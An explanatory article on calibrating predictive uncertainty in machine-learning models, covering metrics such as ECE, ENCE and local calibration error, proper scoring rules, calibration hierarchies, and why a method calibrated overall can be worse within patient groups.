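# Local and global calibration of predictive uncertainty: why the most reliable method can depend on the scale of assessment

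## What does it mean for predictive uncertainty to be calibrated?

Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how wrong its prediction may be. A weather model may give a 70% chance of rain, and a wrist sensor may report a blood pressure of 128, plus or minus 9. Calibration is agreement between these estimates and observed outcomes over a specified collection of cases. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days with a 70% forecast, the forecast is calibrated over those days. The collection has to be specified because a model can be calibrated over a whole test set (the cases its developers hold back to check it) but poorly calibrated for one group of patients within it.

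Calibration matters because people act on the stated probability. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, describe a clinician who starts a drug when a measured quantity exceeds a limit. The device reports a 95% interval that lies wholly above the limit. If such intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician is too confident and misjudges the risk of treating someone who does not need the drug.

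### The forms that stated uncertainty takes

Classification means choosing among categories, and regression means predicting a quantity. The guide by Harris and colleagues covers both for sensors that shine light into the skin to record the pulse. Deciding whether a recording shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is classification, and estimating blood pressure is regression.

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Neural networks compute these probabilities with a function called softmax, which exponentiates a raw score for each class and divides each result by their total. This guarantees that the probabilities sum to one, but not that they match real frequencies. Some methods instead output a set of labels built to contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so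 a larger set indicates more uncertainty.

In regression, predictive uncertainty is usually expressed as a variance, which is the expected squared error of the prediction, or as an interval meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Some models give a whole probability distribution, from which one can calculate both. Converting a variance to an interval requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and most researchers assume a Gaussian, or bell curve. Under a Gaussian, about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and about 95% within two. If the real errors have a different shape, a correct variance can still give wrong intervals.

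Language models express confidence in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. One of these signals can be well calibrated while another is not, so a calibration result for a language model means little unless the reader knows which signal the researchers tested.

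### Calibration of a probability

Take an event that either happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), and a model f that looks at an input X and outputs a probability f(X). The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

The upright bar means "given that". Among cases where the model assigns the event a probability of 0.3, the event should happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other value. For classifiers with many classes, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same condition to whether the predicted class is correct, so 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. This version does not constrain the probabilities of the other classes. Harris and colleagues consider that a drawback in medicine, where the second most likely diagnosis may also matter.

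Calibration is a property of predictions across a population of cases, not of any single prediction. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model is perfectly calibrated if it always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, even though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right.

With limited data, few cases share exactly the same stated probability. Analysts therefore sort cases into bins of similar probability and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the average stated probability. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram can change with the choice of bins, so Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, determine the bins from the data, requiring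 only that the plotted frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds bands around the diagonal that show how far a calibrated model's points could fall from it by chance.

A recent experiment provides the data for one such diagram. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its probability of settling each one. The model then attempted them. After an audit, 87 problems counted toward the results.

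| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Every row falls below the diagonal. The last row contains only one problem. A reader who saw only the diagram could miss this because, as Guo and colleagues note, reliability diagrams do not show how many cases each bin contains.

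Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy and weights each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over the bins. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gets 26 of the 40 right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

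Without bins, the same classifier looks better calibrated. Its average confidence is 0.78 and its overall accuracy is 0.74, a difference of only 0.04, because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other. In the conjecture experiment, the errors don't cancel because the forecasts are too high in every bin. The ECE of 0.513 therefore equals, up to rounding, the difference between the average forecast of 0.617 and the success rate of 0.103. ECE also depends on the number and placement of the bins, which is a separate source of bias.

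### Calibration of a quantity

For intervals, the natural check is to count. Coverage is the share of cases whose observed value falls inside the stated interval:

coverage(p) = (number of cases with yᵢ inside the interval stated for p) / n

A model's 90% prediction intervals are calibrated if their coverage, the fraction that contain the true value, is close to 0.90. Models' intervals often have the wrong coverage. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposes a general method for correcting this by adjusting a trained regression model.

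One level may look fine while others do not, so the coverage calibration error (CCE) covers many. For each of several probabilities pⱼ, the model states a value that the outcome should fall at or below with that probability. The analyst finds the share of outcomes ρⱼ that actually do, and adds up the squared differences:

CCE = Σⱼ (ρⱼ − pⱼ)²

Suppose the levels are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the observed shares are 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. The CCE is 0.0036 + 0 + 0.0036 = 0.0072. The middle of the distribution is in the right place, but the model is overconfident because its 80% interval, from the 0.1 level to the 0.9 level, contains only 68% of outcomes.

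Coverage has a serious weakness because it pools all the cases, so the wide intervals need not belong to the cases with large errors. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, note that a model can score perfectly on such measures even when its predictions are statistically independent of the truth. Levi and colleagues demonstrated the weakness on a synthetic problem in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019). They compared uncertainties that a network had learned with uncertainties drawn at random. After they recalibrated both with Kuleshov and colleagues' method, an interval-based check gave almost identical results for the two.

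Their remedy was the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE. It starts from a condition on the variance. If μ(x) is the prediction and σ²(x) the stated variance, then among cases with the same stated variance the average squared error should equal that variance:

E[(y − μ(x))² | σ²(x)] = σ²(x)

To test this, the analyst sorts cases into M bins by stated variance. In each bin, RMV is the square root of the average stated variance and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. ENCE is the average relative gap between them:

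ENCE = (1/M) × Σₘ |RMVₘ − RMSEₘ| / RMVₘ

For example, a blood-pressure model's predictions might be grouped into two bins. In the first, the predicted typical error is 5 mmHg and the actual figure is 6, a relative gap of 0.2. In the second, the predicted figure is 10 and the actual figure is 9, a gap of 0.1. The ENCE is the average of these gaps, 0.15. The bins matter for the same reason as in ECE. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) warns that uncertainties that are too large in some cases and too small in others can average out to the right total. In the synthetic experiment, ENCE immediately detected the random uncertainties.

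### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, retells an old example about two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other forecasts 100% on some days and 0% on the rest, and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster's predictions help people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

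The first forecaster states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. This gives calibrated forecasts for any event. If 10% of patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a probability of 0.10, then the disease is present in exactly 10% of the cases given that probability. The model is calibrated and its ECE is zero, yet it does not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. ENCE has the same limitation. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) observes that a regression model that assigns the same uncertainty to every case gets an ENCE of zero if that uncertainty is right on average.

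The base-rate forecaster lacks sharpness. For a probability, sharpness means forecasts close to 0 or 1; for a quantity, it means narrow intervals, which analysts often measure by average width. Sharpness alone has no value, since anyone can state tiny intervals. A common aim, which Harris and colleagues adopt, is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The evidence limits how sharp a calibrated forecaster can be. If rain follows a certain barometer reading 70% of the time, a forecaster who has only the barometer and says 100% at that reading is sharper than one who says 70%, but is not calibrated. Masnadi-Shirazi concludes that a forecaster who already makes full use of the barometer can become sharper and stay calibrated only by finding better evidence.

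Scoring rules reward both qualities together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The log score is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. With natural logarithms, a stated probability of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen scores 4.6, while 0.5 scores 0.69.

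Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the event has true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. The same formula splits the average Brier score over many forecasts into two parts when q is the observed frequency among cases that share a forecast. The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures how far the forecasts fail to separate events from non-events, which ECE does not measure.

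The 100 predictions from the ECE example show the difference. The table scores three ways of stating confidence that each prediction is correct.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for 60 cases, 0.60 for 40 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.588 |
| 0.74 for all 100 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.573 |
| 0.80 for 60 cases, 0.65 for 40 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.559 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the third row has better Brier and log scores because it keeps the distinction between the easier and the harder cases. The constant forecast also scores slightly better than the original, because here the original's miscalibration worsens its scores slightly more than its ability to separate cases improves them.

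The conjecture experiment is a more extreme case. The model's Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 0.5 for every problem would have scored better, at 0.25, and forecasting the actual success rate of 0.103, which nobody knew beforehand, would have scored about 0.09. The model's forecasts were still informative. Khaitan and colleagues found that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could have used these forecasts to decide which problems to attempt first, which would not be possible with the same base-rate forecast for every problem.

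The continuous ranked probability score is a similar proper score for regression. It measures the squared distance between the stated distribution and the observed value. All these scores combine calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so a model with a lower Brier score may be better calibrated or may only be better at telling cases apart. A proper score therefore complements a calibration measure but does not replace it.

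### How well calibrated current models are

Researchers once regarded neural networks as well calibrated, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that this was no longer true. On the same set of small images, the average confidence of an old 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data, corrected the problem well on most of their datasets.

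Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six model families on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and found the three newest underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reversed their order by reducing the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. A calibration ranking from web photographs therefore does not reliably predict the ranking on medical images.

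Language models vary more. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared models on 15 labelling tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a median ECE of 0.066, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.073 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.075, while the other 16 language models all had medians above 0.157. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that no one could answer without having been at a particular place. Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. A model can score above 0.1875 and still be perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would score 0.25. That is the worst score a perfectly calibrated model can get, so the model at 0.367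 must have been miscalibrated.

Calibration results are scarce for the newest systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

The difficulty of the questions explains much of the variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The problems in the conjecture experiment were hard, and its design probably widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, since a model that picks the problems it rates most solvable will tend to pick those it has overrated.

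Michael and colleagues also built a test in which they could vary the difficulty without changing the task. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. If half the questions used each margin, the average stated probability would be about 57% and the true one about 51%, a smaller error than for either margin alone.

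## At what scales can calibration be assessed?

Errors can cancel in any test that pools cases, as they did across the two margins in the life-table test, so a model that passes at a coarse scale can fail at a finer one. Researchers therefore assess calibration at several scales, from the whole test set down to a single input.

One invented example illustrates all of these scales. A model reads 1,000 pulse recordings and states the probability that each shows atrial fibrillation (AF).

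| Stated probability of AF | Patient's age | Recording | Number | With AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Under 65 | Any | 250 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 65 or over | Clean | 150 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 65 or over | Distorted by movement | 100 | 65 |
| 0.2 | Any | Any | 500 | 50 |

Where the table says "any", the share with AF is the same for every age or type of recording.

### From the overall average to a single input

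The coarsest check compares two averages. If c(X) is the model's confidence in the class it predicts, and E means the average over all cases, the condition is

P(prediction is correct) = E[c(X)]

The model predicts AF for the first 500 recordings and no AF for the other 500, always with confidence 0.8. It is right 350 times in the first half and 450 times in the second, which is 80% overall, so it passes. A variant makes the comparison for each class. If fₖ(X) is the probability given to class k, then

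P(Y = k) = E[fₖ(X)] for every class k

The model fails this version. Its average stated probability of AF is 0.5, but only 40% of the recordings show AF.

The next check compares cases that have the same confidence:

P(prediction is correct | c(X) = c) = c

Every prediction in the example has confidence 0.8, and 80% are correct. The ECE is therefore zero, even though both of the model's AF probabilities are wrong.

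Class-wise calibration exposes the mistake. It examines the probability given to each class in turn, whether or not the model predicts that class:

P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = p) = p for every class k and probability p

AF is present in 70% of the recordings with a stated probability of 0.8 and in 10% of those with 0.2. The model is overconfident when it predicts AF and underconfident when it predicts no AF, and a check on confidence alone averages the two errors. The developers could correct both errors by changing 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.1.

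Measuring calibration separately for each class can change which method appears best. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, tested histogram binning, which replaces a predicted probability with the frequency observed for similar probabilities in held-out data. On ImageNet, binning all classes together gave a much lower ECE than binning each class separately (0.0147 against 0.0831). When they instead calculated the error for each class and averaged the results, binning each class separately gave the lower error (0.156 against 0.181).

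Calibration within named groups, such as age groups or hospitals, requires the stated probability to be right inside each one. With f(X) as the stated probability of AF, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in G) = p for every group G and probability p

The corrected model is not calibrated within age groups. Among recordings with a stated probability of 0.7, AF is present in 60% of those from patients under 65 and 80% of those from older patients. Multicalibration is approximate calibration within every group in a collection. The groups may overlap, for example when an analyst checks both age and sex.

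Suppose the developers now give the two age groups separate probabilities, 0.6 and 0.8. The older patients' recordings still hide a difference, since AF is present in 90% of the clean ones but only 65% of the distorted ones. If nobody has labelled the distorted recordings, an analyst cannot treat them as a named group. But they probably resemble one another, so the analyst can compare each recording with its neighbours:

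P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X near x) = p for every input x, where p = f(x)

The finest condition applies to each input separately:

f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) for every x

Individual calibration is calibration on each single case. A recording either shows atrial fibrillation (AF) or does not, so one case provides no frequency to compare with a stated probability of 0.9. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that no test on a finite dataset can verify individual calibration for a deterministic model when inputs essentially never repeat exactly.

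### Which conditions imply which

Individual calibration implies all the others. Calibration within groups implies calibration among all cases with the same stated probability, provided the groups together cover everyone. For groups that don't overlap, the proof is an average:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = Σ P(G | f(X) = p) × P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in G) = Σ P(G | f(X) = p) × p = p

The sums run over the groups, whose shares add up to one. The same argument applies to neighbourhoods that divide up all the cases, and averaging again over p gives the overall condition. None of these implications holds in reverse, because the AF model can pass one check and fail the next.

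Measured errors follow a similar rule. If an analyst splits each confidence bin by group and again weights the gaps by the number of cases, the total error cannot fall. After the first correction, the AF model's ECE is zero, but splitting the bins by age raises the error to 0.05 because half of the recordings now have a gap of 0.10.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that with three or more classes, class-wise calibration neither implies calibration of the confidence nor follows from it. A class with a probability of 0.4 may be the most likely class in one forecast and the second most likely in another. Class-wise calibration pools both forecasts, while a check on confidence includes only the first. With two classes, class-wise calibration does imply calibration of the confidence.

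### Measuring calibration among similar inputs

To check neighbourhoods, an analyst has to define which inputs are similar. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, do this with a kernel, a function that gives a larger weight to a pair of inputs the closer together they are. Raw images are hard to compare pixel by pixel, so the kernel compares features that a neural network has learned:

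k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / (dγ))

Here φ(x) is the list of d features for input x, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. The bandwidth γ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The local calibration error, or LCE, is the weighted gap between confidence and accuracy around x:

LCE(x) = |Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) × (c(xᵢ) − correctᵢ)| / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The term correctᵢ is 1 if prediction i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sums include only cases in the same confidence bin as x, so the neighbours have similar features and similar confidence. Luo and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins.

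Take one of the older patients' distorted recordings, after the developers have given the age groups separate probabilities. Its bin contains 100 distorted recordings, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15, and 150 clean ones, where it falls short by 0.10. If the kernel gives every distorted recording a weight of 1 and every clean one a weight of w, then

LCE = |100 × 0.15 − 150w × 0.10| / (100 + 150w)

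With a very wide kernel, w is 1 and the LCE is zero, the same as the ordinary gap for the bin. With w = 0.2, the LCE is 0.09, and when the clean recordings have no weight, it is 0.15. If the kernel is so narrow that only the recording itself counts, the LCE is 0.20 if the patient has AF and 0.80 if not. An LCE based on one recording is weak evidence about calibration, because even a correct probability of 0.8 would give one of these two values.

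Luo and colleagues prove that, as the bandwidth grows, the largest local calibration error (LCE) over all inputs converges to the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin. When they tested an ImageNet classifier with a very small bandwidth, the largest LCE was 1, the worst possible value. They chose bandwidths between these two extremes. If the kernel gives a weight of 1 within a named group and 0 outside it, the LCE measures calibration within that group. Luo and colleagues also use the kernel to recalibrate models.

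The LCE revealed errors that ordinary binning had hidden. In the classifier's best-calibrated confidence bin, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was only 0.006, but the average LCE was 0.041, because overconfident and underconfident predictions lay in different regions of the feature space and cancelled when pooled. In the worst-calibrated bin, the gap was 0.075 and the average LCE was 0.063. The average LCE can be lower than the error of the whole bin because kernel neighbourhoods overlap. The LCE also depends on the features φ. If they do not capture distortion by movement, the distorted recordings will not be neighbours and the LCE may miss their miscalibration.

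### Consistency and adaptivity in regression

In regression, the same question arises about the size of errors. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, works with the z-score, Z = E / u, where E is the prediction error and u is the stated standard deviation. If u is right, the average of Z² should be 1. He distinguishes three conditions:

- Average calibration: the average of Z² over all cases is 1.
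- Consistency: the average of Z² is 1 among cases with the same stated uncertainty u.
- Adaptivity: the average of Z² is 1 among cases with the same input features.

Z-scores keep each error paired with its own uncertainty, which a comparison of overall averages does not. Pernot (2023) randomly shuffled the uncertainties in a calibrated synthetic dataset in a companion paper, *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*. The variance of the errors still matched the average stated variance, with a ratio of 0.98, but the variance of the z-scores, which should be 1, was 53.8.

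A model can be consistent without being adaptive. Suppose a blood-pressure model assigns every patient an uncertainty of 10 mmHg, and the average squared error is 60 for younger patients and 140 for an equal number of older ones. The overall average is 100, which matches the predicted variance. Because every prediction has the same uncertainty, this match is enough to make the model consistent. But the average of Z² is 0.6 for younger patients and 1.4 for older ones, so the model is not adaptive with respect to age.

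A model can also pass a test of adaptivity without being consistent. Suppose the average squared error is 40 for every patient, but the model randomly assigns an uncertainty u of 5 mmHg to half of each age group and 10 mmHg to the other half. The average of Z² is 1.6 where u is 5 and 0.4 where u is 10, so the model is not consistent. These values average to 1 in each age group, so the model passes a test of adaptivity by age.

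This second case depends on testing one feature at a time. If an analyst could condition on the complete input, adaptivity would imply consistency, because the input determines a deterministic model's stated uncertainty. Real datasets rarely contain enough identical inputs for that, so analysts choose a few features and sort the cases into bins. Pernot therefore recommends testing both properties. He makes an exception when the uncertainty always rises or always falls with the feature, because sorting by either then gives the same bins.

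Pernot's main example is a neural network that predicts the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms. Across the 13,885 molecules in the test set, the average of Z² was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1. He then sorted the molecules into 100 bins in three ways and counted the bins whose 95% confidence interval for the average of Z² included 1. For a well-calibrated model, about 95% of bins should pass.

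| Molecules sorted by | Property tested | Share of bins that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Consistency | 86% |
| Molecular mass | Adaptivity | 60% |
| Share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen | Adaptivity | 62% |

For many of the lighter molecules, the stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large, which the first row alone does not show.

Levi and colleagues argued that the condition behind ENCE captures calibration for each individual example if every stated uncertainty occurs only once. Pernot disagrees, because analysts still have to pool neighbouring uncertainties to calculate an average. The uncertainties were also not unique in his example, where recalibration left only 138 distinct values for the 13,885 molecules. ENCE as normally calculated therefore tests consistency, but the same formula tests adaptivity if the analyst bins the data by input features.

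### The statistical and medical hierarchies

Statisticians and medical researchers have each ranked notions of calibration from weak to strong, but they stop at different points. The strongest notion in the statisticians' hierarchy is auto-calibration, a term that *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) traces to a 2011 paper by Tsyplakov. A forecast F, which is a complete probability distribution, is auto-calibrated if

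P(Y in B | F) = F(B) for every set of outcomes B

A strict form of calibration requires that, among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Marginal calibration is weaker and requires only that the forecasts match the outcomes on average over all cases.

Resin and colleagues show the difference with forecasts built from random samples. Suppose the chance of rain is 40% every day, and each morning a forecaster draws ten random outcomes at that rate and uses the share that are rainy as the forecast. The forecasts average 0.4, so they are marginally calibrated. But individual forecasts vary by chance, and it rains on 40% of days whether the forecast is 0.2 or 0.6. Resin and colleagues note that many methods produce forecasts from samples, including weather ensembles and generative neural networks.

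Auto-calibration is also stricter than class-wise calibration. In another of their examples, one forecast gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A second, equally common forecast also gives the first class 0.4, but the true frequency of that class is then 0.2. The two frequencies average to 0.4, so the first class looks calibrated at that probability. Similar cancellations let the forecasts pass all the other class-wise checks.

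With many classes, few cases share an entire forecast, which makes auto-calibration very hard to check. For continuous outcomes, checking it may be impossible. For classifiers, Resin and colleagues suggest the more practical combination of checking the average probability of each class, the confidence, and whether each predicted class is the most common outcome where the model predicts it. The problem is simpler for a binary event because the forecast is a single number. Auto-calibration reduces to the basic condition P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, which *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes as "the universal standard of reliability" for such events.

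The medical hierarchy concerns models that predict a patient's risk of an event. In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels, each of which implies the ones before it:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: the predicted risks are also neither too extreme nor too moderate in general.
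- Moderate calibration: among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk.
- Strong calibration: the event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of the predictors in the model.

To test weak calibration, an analyst fits a line on the log-odds scale, where a risk r becomes log(r / (1 − r)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The model is weakly calibrated if the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, which is a common result of overfitting. This check is informative only on new data, because standard methods for fitting a logistic regression guarantee weak calibration on the data used for fitting, even if the model omits an important interaction between predictors.

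Van Calster and colleagues illustrated the difference between moderate and strong calibration with simulated patients. Four predictors with three possible values each gave 81 combinations. They tested a model that overstated the effects of two predictors and understated the effects of the other two. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate matched the prediction exactly, but for particular combinations of predictor values it was higher or lower than predicted.

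Van Calster et al. (2016) call strong calibration, where predicted risks match event rates for every combination of predictor values, a "utopia". With 100 patients spread over the 81 possible combinations of four predictors, many combinations contained a single patient and so had an event rate of 0 or 1. Even when they used the correct type of model, with 10,000 patients to develop it and another 10,000 to test it, the event rates for the combinations did not match the predicted risks. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration, where event rates match predicted risks among patients with the same predicted risk, because pursuing strong calibration encourages overly complex models. Strong calibration also depends on which predictors are chosen, since patients who are identical on all four could still differ in risk because of something the model leaves out.

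For a yes-or-no event, moderate calibration and auto-calibration are the same condition. The strongest level of the statisticians' hierarchy is therefore only the third of the four medical levels. Resin and colleagues stop there deliberately, following the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that a definition of calibration should involve only forecasts and outcomes. They acknowledge that also conditioning on the inputs gives a stronger requirement, which is crucial for questions of fairness.

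### How the vocabularies clash

Luo and colleagues call ECE a global measure because it summarises the whole dataset and ignores the inputs. Bench and colleagues label it "local" in their metric tables because it compares cases within bins of similar stated probability, but they then report their ECE results under the heading "Global evaluation".

From here on, a "global" check pools all cases or groups them only by the model's stated uncertainty, while a "local" check groups them by their inputs. If two very different patients receive the same confidence, a global check puts them in the same group and cannot detect a difference between them.

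| Measure or property | What divides the cases | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Confidence | Global |
| ENCE, as normally calculated | Stated variance | Global |
| Adaptive calibration error | Probability given to each class | Global |
| Consistency | Stated uncertainty | Global |
| Auto-calibration | The whole forecast | Global |
| Moderate calibration | Predicted risk | Global |
| Adaptivity | Input features | Local |
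| Local calibration error | Confidence and similarity of inputs | Local |
| Strong calibration | Every combination of predictors | Individual, for the predictors used |

Adaptive calibration error has nothing to do with Pernot's adaptivity. Nixon and colleagues introduced it because neural networks often give most of their predictions a confidence near 1, which leaves most equal-width bins almost empty. Their measure adjusts the width of the bins so that each contains the same number of predictions, then averages the gaps over R bins and K classes:

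ACE = (1 / KR) × Σₖ Σᵣ |accuracyₖᵣ − confidenceₖᵣ|

For each class k and bin r, confidence is the average probability given to k, and accuracy is how often k is the true class. The formula does not include the input features.

Other terms are used just as inconsistently. Resin and colleagues found that some researchers use "marginal calibration" to mean class-wise calibration rather than the overall average. "Top-label calibration" sometimes means calibration of the confidence and sometimes a stricter check of confidence within each predicted class. Luo and colleagues describe class-wise calibration as grouping cases by their true class, which differs from conditioning on the probability given to each class. Bench and colleagues also split cases by true class for their "adaptive" AF results, so those results do not test adaptivity in Pernot's sense.

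## How can the better method overall be the worse one for particular groups?

One method can look better calibrated overall than another and still be worse in every group if its errors cancel across groups and the other method's do not.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a drug works for 90% of patients with a certain gene variant and 50% of patients without it, and the two groups are the same size. Method A gives every patient a 0.70 probability of success. Method B gives carriers 0.85 and non-carriers 0.45.

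| | Carriers | Non-carriers | ECE | Average error within groups | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | | | |
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2100 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1725 |

Over all patients, A is perfectly calibrated, because the drug works for 70% of them. B's probabilities are all 0.05 too low, so its ECE is 0.05. But A's probability is 0.20 too low for carriers and 0.20 too high for non-carriers, while B's error is only 0.05 in each group.

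Using method A, a doctor who prescribes the drug only when the predicted chance of success exceeds 60% would give it to everyone, including the non-carriers, whose true chance is 50%. With method B, the doctor would correctly prescribe it only to carriers.

B also has the better Brier score. For a patient whose true probability is q, a stated probability p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Method A therefore scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 for carriers and 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 for non-carriers, an average of 0.21. Method B scores 0.0925 and 0.2525, an average of 0.1725. The log score is also better for B, at 0.517 compared with 0.611 for A.

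### Why the ranking can change

Let f be the stated probability, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and G the patient's group. Three measures of error, from coarse to fine, always satisfy

|E[Y − f]| ≤ E|E[Y − f | f]| ≤ E|E[Y − f | f, G]|

The quantity on the left is the gap between the overall event rate and the average stated probability. The middle one is the average gap among patients with the same stated probability, which is the ECE without the approximation from binning. The one on the right is the average gap among patients who share both a stated probability and a group.

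The proof uses one fact: the size of an average is never greater than the average of the sizes. At any stated probability, the gap for all patients is a weighted average of the gaps for each group:

E[Y − f | f] = Σ P(G | f) × E[Y − f | f, G]

Positive and negative gaps can cancel in this sum, so its absolute value is no larger than the same sum computed with absolute gaps. Averaging this bound over all stated probabilities gives the right-hand inequality. The same argument gives the left-hand inequality when applied to stated probabilities instead of groups.

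The three measures are 0, 0 and 0.20 for method A, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 for method B. A finer check never lowers the true error, but it can raise it more for one method than another. At each stated probability, the increase is twice the smaller, in size, of the positive and negative totals that cancel. Carriers are half the patients and have a gap of 0.20, so they contribute +0.10 to A's overall gap. Non-carriers contribute −0.10, so A's error rises by 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. B's error stays the same because its errors all have the same sign and none cancel.

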